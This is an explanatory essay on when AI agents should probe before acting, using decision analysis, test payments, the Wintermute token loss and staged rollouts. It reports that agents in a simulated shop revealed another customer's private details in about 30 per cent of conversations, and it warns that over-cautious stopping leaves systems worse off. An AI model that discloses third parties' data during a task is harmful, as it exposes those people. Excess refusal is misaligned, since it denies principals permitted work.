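| Retries without undoing the failed attempt | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| Retries after undoing the failed attempt | 9 | 812 seconds |

Retrying helped little when each attempt started from the mess the last one left. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap between three and nine is large, and it suggests that a clean undo helps an agent succeed as well as limiting the damage.

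On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but that figure overstates its ability to repair faults. In eight of the problems, restarting the affected component cleared the fault that the testers had introduced, and STRATUS tended to restart components one by one. A restart would not fix a wrong setting or a broken disk.

Undoing a repair also doesn't always reverse the harm it caused. If severity reaches 30 on a live service, customers see errors until the undo finishes, and orders lost in the meantime may stay lost. STRATUS lets only one of its agents make changes at a time, which reduces the risk that an undo will erase another agent's later work, but this lock doesn't cover human engineers editing the same system. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that covers STRATUS, reports that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories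 and test environments, and that only one study covers agent applications in production.

### Actions that can't be split or left half done

Some actions, such as casting a committee vote, have no smaller version. A practice ballot tests whether the voting system works, but not whether the member is voting for the right motion. Before voting on someone's behalf, an agent has to check the text of the motion, the instructions and the deadline, and should preferably read the vote back to the person.

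Splitting the publication of a secret into steps may offer little protection, because publishing a small part can do most of the damage. A random password of 12 letters and digits has 62¹² possibilities, and a computer that tries a billion a second would need about 100,000 years to try them all. Publishing the first six characters leaves 62⁶ possibilities, which the same computer can try in under a minute. Showing the whole password to a few people isn't a safe first step either, because any of them can pass it on.

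Other actions have stages but cause harm if the agent stops between them. Halfway through a data migration, some customers' records are in the new database and the rest are in the old one, and programs that use either may give wrong answers. In a smaller example from Chen, Pan and colleagues, a repair shuts down a service, updates it and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 22 partway through and ends at 11. An agent that stopped partway out of caution would leave the service worse off than if it had never begun.

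How much doubt should stop an agent depends on what stopping would cost. Suppose a successful migration is worth $2,000, completing a faulty one costs $10,000, and stopping halfway costs $8,000 in lost business. Let *p* be the probability that the migration is faulty. Before the first step, stopping costs nothing, so the agent should start only if 2,000 × (1 − *p*) is greater than 10,000 × *p*, which means *p* must be below about 17 per cent. Halfway through, stopping costs $8,000, so the agent should carry on unless *p* is above about 83 per cent.

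An agent that sees a 50% chance of a fault should therefore refuse to start, but it should finish if it is already halfway. Stopping at that point means a certain loss of $8,000, while continuing has an expected loss of $4,000. The agent should raise its doubt before the first step, when stopping loses nothing. Similarly, a surgeon who doubts the diagnosis should postpone the operation, since stopping after the first incision can leave the patient worse off than either finishing or not starting.

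For a migration, the agent should rehearse the whole procedure on a copy of the data and test that it can restore the backup. It should also check that it has the storage, time and permissions to finish. Before it moves the first record, it should fix anything that failed these checks and get any human approval the migration needs.

Sometimes a different design makes stopping safe. The agent can copy all the records to the new database while the old one stays in use, compare the two, and bring over any changes made in the meantime. It can stop at any time during the copying without harming anyone. It switches the programs to the new database only after this is done. The last step, some weeks later, is to delete the old database, which is the only step that destroys data.

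## Deciding whether a probe is worth its cost

A read-only check usually takes so little effort that an agent can run it without weighing whether it is worthwhile. A test transfer involves fees, some of the supplier's attention and perhaps a day of waiting, and for many actions the answer isn't worth that. In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, published a rule for when information is worth obtaining.

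The agent first finds the best thing it could do now and what that is worth on average. Then it goes through the possible results of the probe, finds the best thing to do after each one, and averages the values of those decisions, weighting each by the probability of the result. The second average minus the first is the *value of information*. The agent should probe if this is more than the probe costs. With *r* standing for a result, that means:

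Sum over all *r* of [Pr(*r*) × value of the best action after *r*] − cost > value of the best action now

The best action now may be to do nothing, and an agent that forgets this option will overestimate the probe's value. Almost any test is better than making a reckless payment, but the agent could avoid the same loss without a test by not paying.

Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, write out the rule for agents built on language models. They include "commit now" in the list of possible probes, with a cost of zero, and the agent picks the option with the highest value after costs. They point out that even a perfect estimate of these values can't help if the right probe isn't on the list. For example, a payout agent whose tools can only search the company's records can't choose a test transfer. They also note that the single cost figure stands for several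 costs, and that privacy and safety may be better treated as limits than as costs.

### The payout in numbers

Suppose the supplier offers a $500 discount if the company pays the $100,000 this week in USDC. Paying the right address is then worth $500. If the address is wrong, the company loses $100,000 and still owes the invoice. The company can also hold, giving up the discount and paying later by a safer route. Holding has a value of zero. The agent puts the chance of a wrong address at 2 per cent.

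Paying at once has an expected value of 0.98 × $500 − 0.02 × $100,000 = −$1,510, so without a test the agent should hold the payment.

A test transfer costs $20, including staff time. Its *sensitivity*, the probability that it fails when the full payout would go wrong, is 95 per cent, which depends on the test's design. It also has a 1 per cent chance of a *false alarm*, where it fails even though the full payout would have gone right. For example, the supplier's contact might miss the few dollars. If the agent sends the full payout only after the test passes, there are four possible outcomes.

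| | Test passes, agent pays | Test fails, agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| Address right | 97.02% chance, gains $500 | 0.98% chance, gains nothing |
| Address wrong | 0.10% chance, loses $100,000 | 1.90% chance, loses nothing |

The top left cell adds about $485 to the plan's value, and the bottom left cell subtracts $100. The test costs another $20, so the plan is worth about $365, compared with zero for holding. Even a perfect test would be worth only $490 before costs, because it could at most let the company collect the discount whenever the address is right.

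With these stakes, paying makes sense only if the chance of error is below the commit threshold of about 0.5 per cent, since a 0.5 per cent chance of losing $100,000 cancels out the $500. A pass lowers the chance of error from 2 per cent to 0.10 ÷ 97.12, or about 0.10 per cent, so the agent can pay. A failure raises it to about 66 per cent, so the agent should hold, even though the address is fine in about a third of failures.

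### How good the test has to be

Each extra percentage point of sensitivity is worth $20, because the address is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and the test would prevent a $100,000 loss in 1 per cent more of them. Each extra percentage point of false alarms costs only $4.90 in lost discounts. Even if the test raised a false alarm one time in five, the plan would still be worth $272. The company should therefore prefer a strict test that fails whenever the supplier's answer is vague or late.

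The plan stops being worthwhile when the test's sensitivity falls below about 77 per cent. At that level, the test misses 23 per cent of wrong addresses, and the expected loss from those misses (about $465) equals what is left of the discount after paying for the test. At 70 per cent, paying after every pass loses about $135 on average.

An agent that knows its test has a sensitivity of only 70 per cent should hold the payout even after a pass, because the chance of error is still about 0.6 per cent, which is above the threshold. It has then wasted only $20. But an agent that wrongly believes the sensitivity is 95 per cent will pay after every pass, and will lose $135 on average on a payout that it would have declined without a test.

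The agent should also compare different probes. Suppose a telephone call to the supplier costs $5, catches 80 per cent of wrong addresses and never raises a false alarm. Paying after a reassuring call is worth $490 − $400 − $5, or $85, so the more expensive test transfer is better. Calling first and sending the test transfer only if the call finds nothing wrong is worth about $440. That estimate assumes that the two checks miss different errors. If the company's contact is an impostor, neither check will detect it.

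### When to pay at once and when to hold

The 2 per cent is a guess, so it's worth seeing how far the answer depends on it.

| Chance of error beforehand | Pay at once | Test, then pay after a pass | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $490 | $474 | Pay at once |
| 0.1% | $400 | $470 | Test |
| 2% | −$1,510 | $365 | Test |
| 5% | −$4,525 | $200 | Test |
| 10% | −$9,550 | −$75 | Hold |

Testing is the best choice when the chance of error is between about 0.026 per cent and 8.6 per cent. The agent can therefore misjudge that chance badly and still make the right choice. The chance might fall below the range for a supplier that the company has paid at the same address every month for years. It could easily be above the range for an address from an unsolicited email, and the agent would then need stronger evidence than one test transfer.

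An upper limit on a probe's value often makes the full calculation unnecessary. If the agent would otherwise act, a probe can't be worth more than the expected loss from acting. At a 0.01 per cent chance of error, that loss is $10, so a $20 test isn't worth running. A paid test also isn't worth running for the typical agent payment of about 41 cents, because it would cost more than the whole amount at stake.

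The limit also depends on whether errors share a cause. In the earlier example of 100 payouts of $500, a test can save at most $5 on average if the errors are independent, but up to $500 if one faulty record would cause them all. So the agent should test once if it suspects the record, but skip the test if it expects only scattered mistakes.

### Results that can't change the decision

If the chance of error before the test is 10 per cent, it would stay above the agent's threshold even after a pass, so the agent would hold. If it is below about 1 in 19,000, it would stay below the threshold even after a failure, so the agent would pay. In both cases the result can't change the decision, so the test has no value even if it is free.

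In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out a general proof that an agent does at least as well on average by deciding after it learns a result as by deciding before. An agent that waits can choose the best action for each result, or ignore the result and take the single action it would have chosen without it. Waiting does better on average only if some result that could really occur would lead the agent to a different action. Skyrms credits the short form of the proof to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, and traces the idea to unpublished notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

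The proof assumes that the information is free and that getting it doesn't change the thing being tested. Skyrms uses a scene from an Abbott and Costello film to show how the second assumption can fail. Costello has to keep a match dry, and when it's needed, he says he is sure it's dry because he lit it earlier. An agent would make the same mistake if it checked a single-use discount code by redeeming it.

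The proof also assumes that the agent will draw the right conclusion from the probe and act on it. An agent that settles on a plan early and pays despite a puzzling reply does neither. A probe is worth less to that agent than the formula gives, and may be worth nothing. Liu and colleagues allow for this by defining the value of evidence relative to a particular agent, so the same probe can be worth running for one agent and useless to another.

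### The value of keeping an option open

So far, the alternatives have been to pay, test or hold for good. In many decisions, the agent can also hold for a while and act later, and what it learns in the meantime has value. Economists worked this out for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studies the choice between developing a natural area and preserving it. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) considers a planned ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forest.

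An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Developing a piece of land is irreversible and would earn $1 million this year. After this year, it would be equally likely to earn another $10 million or do $6 million of damage, and by next year everyone will know which.

A planner who waits until next year can look at the news first and develop only if it is good. This gives an even chance of gaining $10 million, worth $5 million on average, while developing now is worth $3 million. A planner who uses only the average future gain of $2 million values developing next year at $2 million, and so develops now. Arrow and Fisher call the $3 million difference between waiting with the news and waiting without it the *quasi-option value*, which is what the planner gains by being able to use later information.

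Henry proved that a planner who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, made this mistake.

An irreversible action can still be the right choice. If developing the land earned $4 million this year instead of $1 million, developing now would be worth $6 million and waiting would still be worth $5 million. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's point that irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual.

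They also agree with a critic, A. Myrick Freeman, that quasi-option value is a result of a properly built analysis, not a separate estimate to add to it. An agent that compares acting now with waiting and deciding later has already counted the value of flexibility. If its designers also penalize every irreversible action for being irreversible, they count that value twice, and the agent will hold back from actions it should take.

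The result holds most firmly for all-or-nothing choices like the payout. For choices of degree, such as how much land to develop, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails for people who are very unwilling to give up benefits in one period to gain them in another.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Waiting helps only if the agent can learn something in the meantime. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the chance of learning more as a separate condition for waiting to have value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. The payout agent could leave the $100,000 in the company's wallet for a month and learn nothing more about the address.

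Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Some costs, such as the price of materials, change whether or not the firm does anything, and the firm learns about these by waiting. Other costs depend on how difficult the work turns out to be, which the firm learns only by doing some of it.

His two examples lead to opposite conclusions. In the first, a project costs $3 now, and next period the cost will either fall to $2 or rise to $4, with equal probability. The finished project is worth $3.20. If the firm starts now, it gains $0.20. If it waits and goes ahead only if the cost falls, it gains $1.20 half the time, or $0.60 on average, so it should wait.

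In the second example, the firm must spend $1 on a first phase. Half the time that completes the project, and half the time it needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so the project seems to lose $0.20. But the firm can stop after the first phase if a second is needed. It then spends $1 for a half chance of $2.80, an expected gain of $0.40. It should start at once, because it can learn the cost only by doing the first phase, and nothing will change while it waits.

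The first phase of a project works like a probe, but it also completes part of the work. A test transfer completes very little of the payout, so the agent has to justify it almost entirely by the information it provides.

The two kinds of doubt have opposite effects on the decision to start. Pindyck estimated these effects for an American nuclear power station at the end of 1982. A kilowatt of capacity was worth about $2,000 and had an average expected cost of $1,435. With no uncertainty, a utility should have been willing to build at an expected cost of up to $1,550. This limit was below $2,000 because the plant would take years to produce anything. Doubts about the difficulty of construction raised the limit to between $1,609 and $1,881, because starting would bring information. But most of the remaining uncertainty came from changing regulations, which a utility could follow without building.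 When Pindyck included even his low estimate of this second kind, the limit fell below $1,300, and the average plant was no longer worth starting.

An agent should therefore ask what would settle its doubt before it pays for a probe. Suppose the supplier has said it will send a signed notice of its payment details on Friday, and waiting until then would cost the company $60. If the notice would settle the question completely, it is worth $490, so waiting is worth $430 after its cost, compared with $365 for testing today. Testing today would be better only if waiting cost more than about $125.

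Fisher and Hanemann make a similar distinction and warn that people are too ready to assume they can learn the answer only by acting. Drilling exploratory wells may be the only way to find out whether there is oil under the sea off California. But in most of the land decisions they had in mind, the main doubt was about environmental damage or the benefits of preservation, which a research programme could investigate without any development. Pindyck likewise notes in passing that an engineering study sometimes gives a firm a third choice besides building and giving up. For an agent, the equivalent is to look something up or ask somebody, and it should check whether that would be enough before it spends money or acts on a live system to learn.

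If the agent can learn only by acting, whether it should start depends on how much it must do to learn what it needs. Freeman assumed that any development would reveal everything, which makes a tiny first step ideal. Fisher and Hanemann replied that the right amount depends on how quickly information comes in as development grows. Sending a few dollars can show that an address works. Finding out whether a new database can handle a full day's orders takes a load much closer to a full day's orders, and a probe that large may be a worse choice than holding off.

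### When waiting is irreversible too

The land example assumes that an undeveloped forest will still be there next year. In many decisions, though, waiting can also do permanent harm. If pollution is killing a lake, postponing controls until the science is clearer may let the lake die. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the broader point that delay often reduces the benefits of an action and sometimes removes the chance to take it.

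The agent can include this in the same calculation. Suppose the supplier will cancel a delivery worth $3,000 to the company unless the money arrives tonight, and the result of a test transfer would not arrive until tomorrow. The chance of a wrong address is again 2 per cent. Paying tonight is worth about −$1,570, slightly less than before because a misdirected payment would also lose the delivery. Testing first and paying tomorrow is worth $365 − $3,000, or −$2,635, and holding is worth −$3,000.

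All three options are bad, but paying tonight is the least bad on average, and remains so as long as the delivery is worth more than about $1,900. If the chance of error were only 0.1 per cent, paying without a test would be justified for a delivery worth more than about $70. Ben Bernanke stated the principle for business investment in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), writing that a firm should invest only when delaying the project would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

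For an agent that guards a company's systems, delay may be riskier than acting. Suppose it estimates a 30 per cent chance that an outsider has one of the company's passwords. Changing the password at once would interrupt some programs and cost $2,000. Investigating first would take an hour, during which an intruder with the password would do $20,000 of damage on average. Investigating first could save at most $1,400 on average (0.70 × $2,000) by avoiding an unnecessary change. The delay would cost $6,000 on average (0.30 × $20,000), so the agent should change the password now and investigate afterwards.

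The agent can also check whether a deadline is real. In the payout example, one more day would raise the best available result from −$1,570 to $365, so the company should pay up to about $1,900 for an extension, though the supplier may well grant one for free. Fraudsters often invent deadlines to keep people from checking. If the demand for payment tonight came from an unfamiliar sender and raised the chance of a wrong address to 10 per cent, paying would lose about $9,850 on average, and the agent should give up the delivery.

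## Designing a probe that predicts the full action

The payout calculation assumed that the test transfer would catch 95 per cent of wrong addresses. Achieving that rate requires a well-designed probe, and a badly designed one may pass whenever the full action would fail. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive* calls such a probe worse than none.

### The right address on the wrong chain

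Suppose the supplier keeps its money in a smart-contract wallet, an account run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The company's records list the wallet's address but not its chain, and the agent chooses a different chain, Base, because the fees are lower. As in the original example, the payment passes every routine check. The agent sends $5 as a test, sees the payment recorded on Base, and sends the $100,000. But the supplier's wallet program doesn't exist on Base, so the supplier can't spend the money.

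With an ordinary wallet, the mistake is often harmless because the same private key controls the same address on both chains. For the wallets businesses tend to use, the essay recommends treating the destination as a combination of address, chain and token. The token matters because some recipients can't handle "bridged" USDC, a stand-in for USDC that originated on another chain.

The $5 test almost never detects this error, because Base records the transfer either way. A reply from the supplier is better evidence, but its value depends on what the supplier checked. The table uses invented pass rates and assumes that the chance of a wrong chain before any test is 2 per cent and that a correct destination always passes.

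| What counts as a pass | Chance of a pass if the chain is wrong | Chance of error after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The blockchain records the transfer | 100% | 2% |
| The supplier looks up the address in a public record and sees the money | 90% | 1.8% |
| The supplier finds the money in the account it normally uses | 10% | 0.2% |
| The supplier sends the money back | 1% | 0.02% |

Only the last two results bring the chance of error below the commit threshold of about 0.5 per cent.

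A returned transfer shows that somebody controls the address, but that person could be a fraudster. The company should therefore arrange the test by telephoning a contact it already knows at the supplier and asking them to return a particular amount. If the address belongs to a fraudster, the real supplier will have nothing to return.

### The loss of 20 million tokens

In May 2022 the Optimism Foundation, which supports the Optimism blockchain, was due to lend 20 million OP tokens to a trading firm called Wintermute. It sent two test transfers, waited for Wintermute to confirm each one, and then sent the rest. Rekt's *Wintermute* gives the amounts as one token, one million tokens and 19 million tokens. Wintermute then discovered that it couldn't access any of the tokens. It explained that it had supplied the address of a wallet it controlled on Ethereum, which didn't give it control of the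 same address on Optimism.

*The Loss of 20M OP*, an analysis by the wallet's maker, Gnosis Safe, points out that the tokens' arrival at the correct address didn't show that Wintermute controlled it. The second test put about $1.4 million at risk, at the value Rekt gives, and checked nothing that the first test, of a single token, hadn't.

Wintermute believed that nobody else could recover the tokens and began planning a rescue. Before the rescue was ready, an attacker created a wallet at the same address on Optimism and took them. *Hacker returns about $15 million to Optimism* (Locke, 2022) reported that the attacker sold a million tokens but later gave back most of the 20 million.

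In a follow-up message, Wintermute accepted all the blame and described the usual routine, which is to send a test, wait for confirmation and send the rest. In its experience, nobody asks the recipient to prove access, even for large transfers. A member of the Optimism forum suggested requiring that proof by having the recipient spend or withdraw the test money before the main transfer is approved. That rule would have exposed the problem when the first token was sent.

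### Did it execute, or was it what was wanted?

A payment sent on the wrong blockchain passes a simulation because the transaction executes without errors. A useful probe has to give a different result for the wrong action than for the right one, even when both would execute successfully.

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) calls this kind of error a *silent failure*, in which the action takes effect on the wrong target and nothing signals the error. In a *clean failure*, the action has no effect and the agent finds out, so it can try again. Althoubi measured both with 640 edits to 224 Python files, having specified the correct result of each edit in advance.

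Some edits identified their target by line number. When the lines had shifted by one since the agent read the file, these edits silently corrupted 99.1 per cent of the files. Edits that quoted the exact code to replace never silently changed the wrong place, as long as the software refused ambiguous matches. If the software couldn't find the quoted code, the edit failed cleanly.

Payments can use the same approach. Since 2021, Gnosis Safe has offered addresses that include the name of the chain. If the supplier's address specified Ethereum as the chain and the company's software enforced it, the transfer on Base would fail before any money moved. The company would then notice the mistake without needing a clever test.

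However, it wouldn't show that the company was paying the right supplier. A fraudster can provide an address with a correct chain name, just as an agent can quote the right lines of code and replace them with something harmful. Althoubi's checks likewise cover whether software can carry out an action as written, not whether the action is a good idea.

### When the good and bad cases look the same

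Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a limit on what any agent can do with uninformative observations. In their example, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The agent's search tool returns only the first match, whether there is one reservation under that name or two. If there are two, the user may mean the one that the tool doesn't show.

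Suppose everything the agent is allowed to read has the same distribution of results whether there is one reservation or two. The agent starts with the same instruction in both cases, so it has the same probability of making any particular first move. If that move is a search, the results follow the same distribution, so the probabilities for the second move are also the same. The same reasoning applies to each later move until the agent cancels a reservation or asks a question. An agent that cancels without asking 80 per cent of the time when there is one reservation must therefore do so 80 per cent of the time when there are two.

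Neither better reasoning nor a warning in the agent's instructions helps. If a warning lowers the rate of cancelling from 80 to 50 per cent when there are two reservations, it does the same when there is only one. The agent becomes more cautious but no better at recognising when caution is necessary. In the experiments that accompany the proof, agents acted about as often with a hidden second record as without one.

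The proof also covers worlds that look slightly different. Let ε be the largest difference between the two worlds' probabilities for any set of records of what the agent did and saw. The agent's chances of acting before it asks then differ by at most ε between the worlds. If ε is 0.04, an agent that acts 80 per cent of the time in the good world must act at least 76 per cent of the time in the bad one.

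To do better, the agent needs an observation that differs between the worlds. It could use a search tool that lists every match. If the two reservations are for different days, it could also ask the user which day the flight leaves. But asking doesn't help when the answer would be the same in both worlds. When the Optimism Foundation asked, Wintermute confirmed that the tokens had arrived, which was true whether or not Wintermute could spend them.

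### Acquiring, transforming and probing

When an agent can't tell the good case from the bad one using its observations, it has to look for better evidence. Liu and colleagues describe three kinds of action that can provide it.

*Acquiring* means getting evidence that exists but that the agent doesn't have. The payout agent could read the supplier's contract to see whether it names a chain, or ask the supplier directly.

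*Transforming* changes the form of evidence that the agent already has. If the agent splits the destination into address, chain and token, it will notice that the chain is blank. If it puts the invoice's address next to the one in the records, a changed character is easier to spot. Transforming adds no new observations, so it can't distinguish two cases when the agent's evidence is the same for both. But agents also overlook evidence they already have, and rearranging a record takes very little work.

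*Probing*, in their narrower use of the word, means creating evidence that doesn't exist yet. One of their examples is ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory where an agent can build an electric circuit to find out whether an unknown material conducts, even if no document in the simulation contains the answer. A returned test transfer works the same way, because nobody may know whether the supplier can spend money on Base until somebody tries.

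### A different path or a larger scale

A probe can succeed because it takes an easier path than the full action. Suppose the company's wallet holds $2,000 in ordinary USDC and the rest in the bridged version. The agent sends a $5 test in ordinary USDC, and the supplier returns it. The agent then sends the $100,000 mostly in bridged USDC, which the test didn't use and the supplier's systems can't handle.

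Other failures appear only at full size. After the theft, Wintermute promised to replace the stolen tokens but declined to buy all 20 million at once, because that would push up the price. Buying a few tokens would not have shown how much the full purchase would raise it.

A simple kind of automated exchange shows why. It holds a pool of tokens and a pool of dollars, and sets its prices so that the two quantities multiplied together stay constant. If it starts with one million of each, a buyer pays about $1,001 for 1,000 tokens, ignoring fees. Buying 500,000 tokens instead would cost $1 million, or $2 each. An agent that relied on the small purchase would expect to pay about $1 per token for the large one, half the actual price. It could have calculated the actual price from the size of the pools without buying anything.

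### An effect too small to see

A small step may also cause the same harm as the full action, but too faintly for anyone to notice. Scientists have long disagreed over whether this problem rules out field tests of *stratospheric aerosol injection*, a proposal to cool the planet by adding reflective particles to the upper atmosphere. Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by about 0.5°C the next year. Eruptions in 2008 and 2009 released a tenth of that or less, and scientists couldn't distinguish any effect on the climate from natural variation.

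Suppose global temperature varies at random by about 0.1°C from year to year. To detect a cooling of 0.1°C with reasonable confidence, researchers would need to compare about eight years with the particles and eight years without. Detecting a cooling of 0.01°C would take about 800 years of each. Random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of years, so an effect one-tenth the size takes 100 times as long to detect.

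Some critics conclude that only full deployment of geoengineering would be a real test. The Nation's *Why Geoengineering Is ‘Untested and Untestable’* quotes Martin Bunzl, a philosopher at Rutgers University, who argues that a doctor can try a vaccine on one person without endangering everybody else, but nobody can close off part of the atmosphere for an experiment.

In *Can we test geoengineering?*, MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011) used a climate model to dispute that conclusion. They varied the strength of sunlight in regular cycles, whose effects are easier to separate from gradual warming than those of a constant change. They estimated that a ten-year test at about a tenth of the strength needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide could show with 90 per cent confidence that the climate's response was at most 1.5°C greater than estimated. This limit is loose, and an accurate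 estimate could take several decades.

A short test could still greatly exaggerate the effect of a permanent programme on rain. In the model, rainfall over India changed about six times as much per degree of temperature change in a two-year cycle as in a 64-year cycle. A short test would also miss changes that take decades to appear, such as those in ocean circulation. Because the team varied sunlight directly, the model couldn't show whether particles would behave differently in a thick cloud than in clean air.

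The two sides disagree less than they seem to. MacMynowski and colleagues accept that their test, which would affect the whole planet, could accurately be called a "sub-scale deployment". *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) concludes that small experiments can settle many safety questions but can't determine the effect on the climate. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) simulates actual deployment and finds that even its effects become distinguishable only after about 8 to 14 years.

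Agents face the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent changes an online shop's checkout page in a way that lowers the share of visitors who buy something from 3.0 to 2.9 per cent. If it shows the new page to 1,000 visitors and the old page to another 1,000, random variation will hide the difference. To detect the fall with the same confidence as in the temperature example, it would need about 230,000 visitors in each group. If the trial with 1,000 visitors per group goes smoothly, the agent can rule out a disaster, such as a broken payment button, but it learns almost nothing about a small loss of sales.

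### Probes that change or reveal something

Some probes alter what they measure. Suppose an agent wants to know how fast a database will answer a large query after a restart. It runs the query five times and averages the results. The first run loads the data into memory, so the next four are much faster, and the average understates how long the query takes after a restart.

People and other agents can also react to a probe. If the payout agent asks a seller's agent for prices on ten different quantities, the seller may infer strong demand and raise all ten prices. The payout agent then learns what the seller charges a customer who asks for ten prices, which may differ from what it would charge otherwise. Liu and colleagues advise interpreting such a response together with the conditions that produced it.

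A probe can also disclose private information. Zhao and colleagues simulated a shop in which two customers shared a name and postcode. A lookup that returned both accounts helped agents tell them apart, but in about 30 per cent of conversations the agent repeated the other customer's private details to the user. When the lookup hid the house numbers, agents read out the street names so that the user could choose. This revealed the other customer's street in nearly two-thirds of the conversations where such a disclosure was possible.

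Another version required the user's street first and returned an account only if the street matched. Agents then revealed nothing about the other customer and completed about as many tasks as when there was only one customer. This result depended on the user being honest and knowing the street. A stranger who knew it could have accessed the account, so a real shop would still need to verify the user's identity.

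### Checks that put nothing at risk

European banks now check payees in a similar way. When a payer enters an account number and a name, the payer's bank sends both to the payee's bank, which compares them with its records. Article 5c of the European Union's rules for euro credit transfers requires banks to do this before the payer can authorise the payment, whatever channel the payer uses, so an agent that pays through a bank's software interface should get the check too. The rule has applied in the euro area since 9 October 2025 and will apply in the rest of the EU from 9 July 2027.

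The European Central Bank, or ECB, lists the possible results as "match", "close match", "no match" and "other". For a close match, the payer also sees the name registered to the account. This helps a payer who has made a spelling mistake, but it also discloses a little about the account holder.

The check is free, moves no money, and catches an error that a settled test transfer would miss. If a fraudster has replaced the supplier's account number with their own, a €1 test will settle normally, but the name probably won't match. The check won't detect an inflated invoice or a supplier who never delivers. It also can't help with the USDC payout, because no bank can compare the supplier's address with a name.

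A poor result doesn't stop the payment. The law requires banks to let the payer authorise it anyway, and Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* warns that the money will still go to the account number entered. If the bank met its obligations, the payer bears the loss. Businesses can also opt out of the check when they submit many payments as a package. A company that tests a new supplier with a single payment and then sends the large sum through such a package may therefore have no check on the larger payment.

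False alarms are the main weakness. In *Verification of Payee*, a post for the Euro Banking Association, Kirchmann explains that banks have no common standard for comparing names. Trade names, shortened names and accounts that collect money for someone else can produce a mismatch. Kirchmann adds that frequent mismatches may lead customers to ignore later warnings.

This could happen quickly. Suppose 10 of 10,000 payments have the wrong account, and the check flags 95 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the correct ones. It will raise about 500 false warnings and nine or ten true ones, so about one warning in 54 is real. An agent shouldn't abandon a payment because of one warning, but it shouldn't dismiss the warning. It can ask a known contact for the supplier's registered name and run the check again.

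Checks of software commands involve a similar trade-off between catching invalid commands and rejecting valid ones. Althoubi's fullest check caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands but also rejected 10 per cent of valid ones. A simpler version, which tested only whether the command was well formed and the program existed, caught half the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. An agent can block any command that fails the simpler check and look again at those that fail only the fuller one.

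### Questions for judging a proposed probe

1. What result would the probe give if the full action were going to go wrong? The agent should write this down before it runs the probe, next to the result it expects if all is well. If the two are the same, it needs a different probe.
2. Does the probe use the same account, chain, token, software and permissions as the full action?
3. Which failures would appear only at full size? The agent has to look for these in some other way, such as by calculating the price of a large purchase.
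4. How large would a harmful effect have to be for anyone to notice it, and how long would that take?
5. Who reports the result, and what did they check? A known contact who has spent the test money provides better evidence than one who has only seen it arrive.
6. What does the probe use up, change or reveal?
7. Could a free check answer the question just as well?

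## Choosing the size, number and spacing of the steps

One returned transfer can show that an address works, because the full payout goes to the same address. Many tasks repeat an action with different details each time, so one success shows much less. Suppose an agent has to email 50,000 customers of an electricity company about their new prices. It can send the emails in batches and check each batch before sending the next, but it can't take back an email that a customer has read.

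If the agent has put the wrong date in the template, every email is wrong, and anyone who reads the first one carefully will notice. Another error might affect only one email in a thousand, perhaps because the template gives the wrong price for an old tariff that a few customers are on. In a run of 50,000 emails, about 50 customers would then receive a wrong price, and the first batch may not include any of them.

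### How many emails it takes to find an error

If each email has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability that a batch of *n* emails contains at least one wrong one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one email is right, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* are. If an error affects one email in a thousand, the chance that a batch contains at least one example is 9.5 per cent for 100 emails, 63 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 3,000.

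These figures assume that somebody recognises any wrong email. If the company relies on complaints and one in ten affected customers complains, a batch of 1,000 has only a 9.5 per cent chance of revealing the error. The agent can avoid most of this loss of detection by checking the emails in each batch against the price list.

After a batch with no errors, the agent needs to know how common errors could still be. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a simple rule for this, because some were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. If *n* independent trials all go well, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is at most 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues credit this "rule of three" to the statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983, and recommend it for more than 30 trials.

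The three comes from the batch formula, which gives about a 5 per cent chance of a clean run when *n* × *p* equals 3. A higher error rate would make a clean run even less likely.

| Emails sent without an error | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong emails this would mean among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 47 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 12 |

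Small steps therefore catch errors that affect everything but often miss rare ones. How much this matters depends on the harm. If each wrong price costs the company $20 to correct, 50 of them cost $1,000, and the agent may reasonably accept the risk. If each wrong email discloses another customer's bank details, the agent should look for the error before sending anything, for example by generating all 50,000 emails and having a program check each one.

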